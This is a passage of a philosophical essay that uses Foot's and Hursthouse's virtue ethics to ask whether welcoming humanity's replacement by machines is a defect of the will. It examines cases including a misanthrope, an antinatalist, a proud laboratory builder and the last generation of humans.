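Foot thought that the will, the capacity to choose and act for reasons, can be defective in the same sense as a root or an eye. Human beings need temperance because of the way they live, just as owls need good night vision because of the way they live. She told Voorhoeve that virtues are "intelligent dispositions to take certain things as reasons for action" and that vices are defects of the will. A callous man, for example, sees that a child has fallen off her bicycle but doesn't see it as a reason to stop.

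Foot used to think that people have reasons to act only if they have certain desires, so that someone who cared nothing for morality might have no reason to follow it. Her friend Warren Quinn changed her mind by asking why practical rationality would be so important if it could be rational to do despicable things. Foot concluded that philosophers had been wrong to define rationality first, for instance as satisfying one's desires, and then struggle to show that it can be rational to be good. She came to think that an account of rationality must itself make sense of goodness. When Voorhoeve mentions a "cool calculating man" who will never care about morality, she grants that "irrational" may not be quite the word for him, but she still calls him defective because he fails to recognise and act on a reason.

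On this view, a person can have a defective will without wronging anyone. Foot thinks people who neglect themselves have a defect of the will, just as unjust people do. So pointing out that humanity's replacement would harm nobody does not answer the charge. Calling a will defective is also different from blaming the person. An owl is not to blame for its poor eyesight, and a man who grew up among callous people may have become callous through little fault of his own.

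### What "welcoming" can mean

Someone can expect humanity's replacement without welcoming it. In *Hope and the Virtues*, the philosopher John Cottingham points out that a person could fervently hope that the Earth will escape a collision while fully expecting the impact. Similarly, Richard Sutton's four reasons for thinking that succession is inevitable are only reasons to expect it, and a person could accept all four and still dread it.

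Suppose a government proposes that people stop having children and leave the Earth to machines. Bruno has no say but wishes the plan success. Carla would prefer it to fail, but she has accepted that it will go ahead and is trying to make the best of it. Dev has a vote and chooses the plan. Elin helps to bring it about by training the machines.

Dev and Elin clearly exercise their wills. Bruno only has a desire, but Hursthouse evaluates desires and emotions as well as actions, so his wish is not exempt. Carla's attitude is the hardest to criticise because she still wants humanity to continue and cannot stop the plan. If her vote could defeat it and she stayed at home, we would find it hard to tell her acceptance from a choice.

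### Killing and dispossession

If the machines are going to kill people, or take their homes and farmland, then Elin and Dev are both acting unjustly. This is true whatever the continuance of the species means and whether or not it gives anyone a reason to act. Foot would argue for people's rights by looking at the good that depends on them. She says society depends on a strict requirement not to kill people and take their tools, whereas nobody could take seriously a right not to be annoyed.

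The happiness of the successors does not change this, just as a burglar who gives the money to a happier family has still stolen it. It would also be unjust to help machines exterminate a city of peaceful Martians, so the wrong does not consist in the damage to our species. Even Bruno's wish would be cruel if he knew what the plan involved, because he would be hoping for the murder of his neighbours. The plan could be unjust without any killing, for example if the government refused food or housing to couples who had children.

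It is much harder to say what is wrong, if anything, with welcoming a replacement that nobody forces on anybody.

### An argument for calling it a defect

Foot's view of the will and Hursthouse's virtue criterion together suggest an argument that neither of them makes:

1. A good human will expresses the virtues.
2. The virtues do not work against the continuance of the species.
3. Welcoming humanity's replacement expresses a disposition that does work against it.
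4. So welcoming humanity's replacement is a defect of the will.

The premises do not quite establish the conclusion, because they show at most that the disposition is not a virtue, and plenty of traits are neither virtues nor vices. Foot's discussion of talkativeness suggests what is missing. She was astonished that Aquinas counts loquacity as a vice and asked a student why. The student answered that someone who is always talking has no time to think, which Foot held that everybody needs to do. To show that a trait is a vice, then, we have to find a human need that it keeps people from meeting.

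People who welcome humanity's replacement will ask whose needs their attitude interferes with. Nobody alive today needs human beings to exist in three hundred years, at least not in the way that a talkative person needs to think. Hursthouse could answer that a kind of living thing needs new members even if no individual does. But this answer will persuade only people who already accept the continuance of the species as a standard for judging people. Of the ends Hursthouse lists, that is the one whose authority over a rational person is hardest to defend.

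The first premise is true on Foot's and Hursthouse's view, but it does not mean that everything a good person hopes for comes from a good trait. An owl with excellent eyes will miss a mouse in thick fog. Similarly, a kind and sensible woman might welcome the end of humanity because scientists she trusts have told her that an incurable disease will make every future child's life short and agonising. If the scientists are wrong, the fault is in her information, not her will. Copp and Sobel also observe that an attitude can be transient and isolated, while a virtue is a complex state of character. Many people have thought, after an evening of bad news, that the planet would be better off without us, and no longer thought so the next morning.

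The second premise should be only that virtues do not usually work against the continuance of the species. Among the last few hundred people on earth, justice would forbid forced pregnancy even if the group died out as a result. Justice would still be a virtue, because we judge it by its part in human life generally. The qualified premise allows that compassion might also lead a good person to welcome humanity's end in rare circumstances, such as those in which Handfield thinks impartial reasons would favour extinction because all future lives would be wretched.

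### A wish that changes nothing

The third premise is the most doubtful, because many people who welcome replacement never do anything about it. Henrik, a retired postman, thinks the world would be better run by machines, with people gone. He has never told anyone. He brought up three children, and he repairs his neighbours' bicycles for free. It is hard to see how his wish could work against anything.

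Hursthouse's account of animals suggests that welcoming humanity's replacement could be a defect even in someone who never gets to act on it. She considers an animal defective if it does not fear its predators. A fearless deer might live safely on an island without wolves, but it would still be defective because it would not run if a wolf arrived. Similarly, Henrik might vote for Dev's plan if he ever got the chance. His wish would then belong to a disposition that works against the species, and only his lack of opportunity would make it harmless. But he might instead think of his grandchildren and vote no. If so, his wish is more like a daydream than a disposition to act, and the comparison with the deer no longer applies.

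A wish might also be bad because of what it is a wish for. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whose theory Copp and Sobel describe, holds that it is good to love good things for themselves and to hate evil things for themselves. He can say that secretly enjoying another person's pain is bad even if it never affects how we treat them. But to apply this to Henrik, we would have to assume that humanity's existence is good in itself. This is the value reading of the second end, which Hursthouse's text hardly supports, and Copp and Sobel think she would reject Hurka's whole approach.

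Hursthouse can make the more modest claim that a person's feelings are part of his character. An honest person may be "delighted when honesty triumphs", in a phrase Copp and Sobel quote. A colleague who is privately pleased by our failures probably envies us, even if he always behaves well. What Henrik's wish shows about him depends on his other feelings. If he also enjoys news of earthquakes, the wish is part of an ugly set of feelings. If he just admires machines and thinks people make a mess of things, there may be nothing wrong with his will.

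Charles Rubin, a political scientist, argues that such wishes do have effects when enough people share them. His 2023 article in The New Atlantis, *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, reviews a book by the critic Adam Kirsch about people who look forward to the end of humanity. Kirsch writes that if we knew our species would disappear in fifty years, the projects that give our lives meaning would become absurd. Rubin thinks making extinction our goal would be even worse, and asks why anyone would then maintain institutions, repair bridges or have children. He does not blame present troubles on people who welcome extinction, but he expects their ideas to contribute to such neglect.

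This is a reasonable worry about extinction without successors, but it is weaker when people expect successors. Someone who believes machines will inherit the bridges has a reason to maintain them. The worry about having children remains, because parents would be raising children for a future they hope will not contain people.

### Always, never, or depending on the reasons

Welcoming humanity's replacement is sometimes a defect of the will, but not always. The woman whom the scientists misled does not have such a defect, and neither does someone who welcomes replacement in a passing gloom. It can be a defect because what people hope for shows what they count as a reason, so an opinion about humanity's future has more to do with character than an opinion about the age of the universe.

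Whether welcoming humanity's replacement is a defect more plausibly depends on a person's reasons, which is how Hursthouse judges vegetarians. But if someone welcomes replacement out of contempt or vanity, we can criticise him without mentioning the species, so its continuance may add nothing to the criticism. Looking at particular people makes it clearer whether it does.

### The misanthrope

Greta has inspected slaughterhouses for thirty years. She thinks humans are cruel and prefer not to know it, and she would be glad to see machines replace them.

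Kidd (2021), in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, defines misanthropy as systematic condemnation of the moral character of humankind as it has come to be. He argues that it need not involve hatred of humanity, as most people assume it does. He draws on the philosopher David Cooper, whose book *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018) bases its case largely on what people do to animals. According to the abstract of *Animals Misanthropy and Humanity*, Cooper also thinks that we compare badly with animals morally. A misanthrope in Kidd's sense has to show that our failings are found nearly everywhere and are entrenched in the way we live. Otherwise a critic could blame only a few monsters, or only terrible times such as civil wars.

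Greta's judgement may be true, and seeing a truth about people is not a defect of the will. But it doesn't follow that humanity should disappear. Kidd says that a misanthrope needs no theory of human nature, because the way we now live may sustain our failings. If he is right, machines that took over our slaughterhouses and banks might acquire the same failings.

Misanthropes have also responded to their judgement in different ways. Kidd takes two types from Kant: the Enemy of Mankind, who wishes people harm, and the Fugitive from Mankind, who avoids them. He adds the Activist, who tries to reform humanity, and the Quietist, who lives modestly in a corrupt world without expecting to change it. Confucius was an Activist for most of his career, although he sometimes despaired of his efforts. Cooper prefers quietism, which he distinguishes from indifference because a Quietist can still relieve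 the suffering within reach. Of the four, the Enemy is most likely to welcome humanity's end. Kidd's examples include people in an online forum who ask where the giant meteor is when you need one.

In *What is So Bad about Misanthropy?*, Gerber (2002) calls misanthropy a vice, but by misanthropy she means hatred and disgust. She is especially concerned with people who love nature and dislike their own kind. Some use the wilderness to get away from other people, while others assume that human beings can only harm it. Her criticism therefore applies to the Enemy more clearly than to Kidd's Quietist. It also applies to anyone who no longer believes that people could live in the world without ruining it, which is close to Greta's view.

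In *Virtuous Misanthropes*, Halwani (2024) asks whether a person can judge humanity a failure and still be virtuous. A sympathetic teacher thinks that a student who keeps failing her assignments is struggling and needs help, while a condemnatory teacher thinks that she isn't trying. Halwani applies the same contrast to a woman he once saw kick a pigeon out of her way and swear at a bystander who objected. We can see her as troubled and her weakness as typical of human beings, or see her as corrupt and her wickedness as typical. He argues that the sympathetic outlook leaves room for all the virtues, even in someone who dislikes people in general, but that the condemnatory outlook makes the virtues difficult. For instance, it is hard to be a real friend while regarding people's failures as signs of a wicked character, because friends fail too.

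Halwani does not discuss replacement, but his example of the student extends to it. A sympathetic teacher wants the student to pass. If he is delighted that an abler student will take her place, he has given up on her. Likewise, if Greta wants people to treat animals decently, she has a reason to regret that they may never learn to. She might still think replacement the lesser evil if the slaughter would otherwise go on for centuries, but she would judge so sadly, for the animals' sake. If she is simply glad at the prospect of humanity's end, she probably feels contempt for people, and contempt is a defect whether or not the species continues.

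### The person who despairs of human nature

Nadia has worked for twenty years in countries at war. She pities people more than she condemns them. She thinks evolution has given them needs that can never all be met together, and she hopes someone will build creatures whose needs are compatible.

Bernard Williams held a philosophical version of her view, though he was not writing about humanity's successors. He doubted that human needs and capacities can fit together, and according to Settegast, he thought the sorry course of human history confirmed this. People want security, for example, but grow bored when they have it. They are capable of great loyalty to a group, but often express it by hating another group.

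This seriously challenges Hursthouse's view because she requires the four ends to work together. She recognises that in human beings, unlike other animals, the ends can conflict (pp. 249–251). If Williams is right, there may be no character that serves all four. In a passage quoted in *A summary of Chapter 11 Objectivity*, Hursthouse writes that if we are by nature "just a mess", any people who flourish are "an extraordinary accident".

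Hursthouse again replies that we interpret history through our ethical beliefs, and that anyone who asks how to live already assumes that some way of living could suit human beings. One reader of the history of slavery notices that people finally abolished it, while another notices how long they put up with it. She thinks Williams's interpretation expresses a particularly pessimistic outlook, which amounts to scepticism about ethics as a whole. Settegast explains that we cannot verify the more hopeful belief from a neutral standpoint, but we affirm it in practice whenever we reason about what to do.

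The reply is strong against someone who thinks nothing we do makes any difference, but weaker against Williams. A doctor whose patient cannot recover still has reasons to prefer one treatment to another, and a person who expected no complete harmony in human life could still look for the least bad way to live. Ethical thought seems to need only the hope that people can live better than they do now.

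Even this smaller hope counts against Nadia's conclusion. She thinks people are too badly made to run a peaceful village, yet she trusts them to design creatures who will live in peace. She could answer that designing creatures with a good nature is easier than living well with a bad one. But she would still need people to agree about what a good life is, resist the temptation to build obedient soldiers, and hand over power without a fight. People who could do all that could probably also do much to improve life in the villages.

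Whether Nadia's will is defective depends on what her despair does to her. If it comes from exhaustion or depression, it is an ailment, like a bad knee, and not a vice. It may also be an honest mistake, since the evidence is vast and hard to assess. Despair becomes a defect when it stops her from seeing reasons she would otherwise see, such as the chance that a ceasefire might hold if somebody helped to negotiate it. The hope that people can live better matters here as a habit of noticing such reasons, as well as a belief about the future.

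### The proud builder

Viktor runs a laboratory. He wants people to remember him as the maker of the beings who inherited the Earth, and he works hard to make this happen.

Kirsch has some admiration for people like him. The people in his book include radical environmentalists who want nature to recover without us and transhumanists, who want technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Some transhumanists expect artificial intelligence to replace us. Kirsch credits all of them with "high ethical ambitions", including the hope for cosmic dominion and the love of knowledge, and he sees their willingness to give up humanity as a kind of self-sacrifice. Rubin thinks this is too generous to transhumanists, because they promise immortality, new pleasures and more individual choice.

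Rubin's doubt seems right about Viktor. He will have his fame, and people who would have liked to have grandchildren will lose something. Foot's example of someone who says that being fashionable is the most important thing in life fits him well. She suggests that such a person is defective in recognising the weight of reasons. Wanting to dress well is not wrong, and neither is Viktor's pride in good engineering, but he treats his achievement as important enough to settle the future of everyone else's descendants.

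A modest builder would be harder to criticise. Suppose Viktor worked anonymously and went ahead only because everyone on earth had freely agreed. He would be neither vain nor arrogant, and nobody could complain of injustice. We could object only to his conviction that the arrival of better beings is a good enough reason for humanity to end. If we accept Hursthouse's ends, this conviction is a defect of practical reason, because a good human being would not find that reason sufficient. Otherwise, we have no objection left. So the continuance of the species does add something to the criticism, though it takes a very unusual case to show it.

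### The antinatalist

Oona believes that having children is always wrong, and she is pleased by the idea that people will die out and leave the planet to machines.

Kidd's *Philosophical Misanthropy*, in Philosophy Now, puts antinatalists, including the Voluntary Human Extinction movement, at the more extreme end of the practical condemnation of humanity. But antinatalists have many different reasons, and only some of them involve condemning anybody. Häyry and Sukenick's *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* collects more than a dozen justifications. Some people think that humans are evil or that they make other species suffer. Others think that their children's lives would be bad, that nobody can consent to being born, or that children are a nuisance.

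Antinatalists also disagree about extinction. The Greek philosopher Democritus reportedly thought that raising children is perilous, and that anyone who needs a child would do better to get one from friends. This advice works only if the friends keep having children. Häyry and Sukenick call modern positions of this kind "selective pronatalism" because they discourage some births and allow others. Oona's view is unconditional, and if everyone adopted it, humanity would die out.

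If Oona thinks it is wrong to create people because they will suffer without having agreed to live, she should object to making conscious machines for the same reason. She could consistently welcome a world of machines that feel nothing, or one with no machines at all. Her argument therefore supports extinction but gives her no reason to welcome happy successors.

Häyry and Sukenick find the argument that all lives are bad unconvincing and the argument from consent complicated. They argue instead that having children gives meaning to almost everyone's life only because adults manipulate the young into a pronatalist way of life before they can form their own ideas of happiness. They think that people who value freedom should not accept this, and that a voluntary end to the species need not disturb us very much. Hursthouse would probably answer that every upbringing shapes children before they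 can judge it. Parents also teach honesty and kindness that way, and children can later examine what they were taught, as Neurath's sailors replace the planks of their ship. If manipulation means something worse, such as lying to girls about what motherhood is like, we can stop doing it and still have children.

Unlike Viktor, Oona may be moved entirely by compassion. If she has a defect, it is that she gives too much weight to one kind of reason, treating the certainty of some suffering as decisive against every life, however good. Foot would count this as a defect of practical reason. Oona would deny that she has misjudged anything. Hursthouse could only appeal to Oona's other beliefs, for instance that she was right to help her sister through a difficult pregnancy, or that her own childhood was worth having. Some antinatalists might give up those beliefs too. If Oona secretly put contraceptives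 in the water supply, she would be doing an injustice to everyone who drank it, however compassionate her motive.

### The last generation

Agnes is eighty-four and is one of the last thousand people on earth. An illness made everyone infertile when she was a girl. Machines look after her, and she taught one of them to play the cello. She is glad that something will still be playing music when she and her friends are dead.

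The argument that Agnes's attitude is a defect fails at its third premise, because she has not preferred machines to people. Humanity will end whatever she feels, and she is glad only about what comes afterwards. If she would be overjoyed at the discovery of a cure, she wants the species to continue as much as anyone does. Her gladness is like that of a childless woman who leaves her garden to the neighbours. It even seems to be a good trait, because she is happy that others will enjoy what she can't. Someone in her position who wanted to smash the cello would have a worse character.

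If Agnes's generation could still have children and had decided against it because the machines made them so comfortable, her gladness might be a way of not thinking about a choice that she and her friends had made. Kirsch ends his book with the hope that "we" will not have the bad luck to belong to the last generation. Rubin calls this irresponsible, because Kirsch has come to accept the end of humanity while hoping that somebody else will have to live through it. Someone who welcomes replacement in the distant future but would hate to be in Agnes's place, with no children anywhere and nobody younger than seventy, may not have thought very hard about what he is hoping for.
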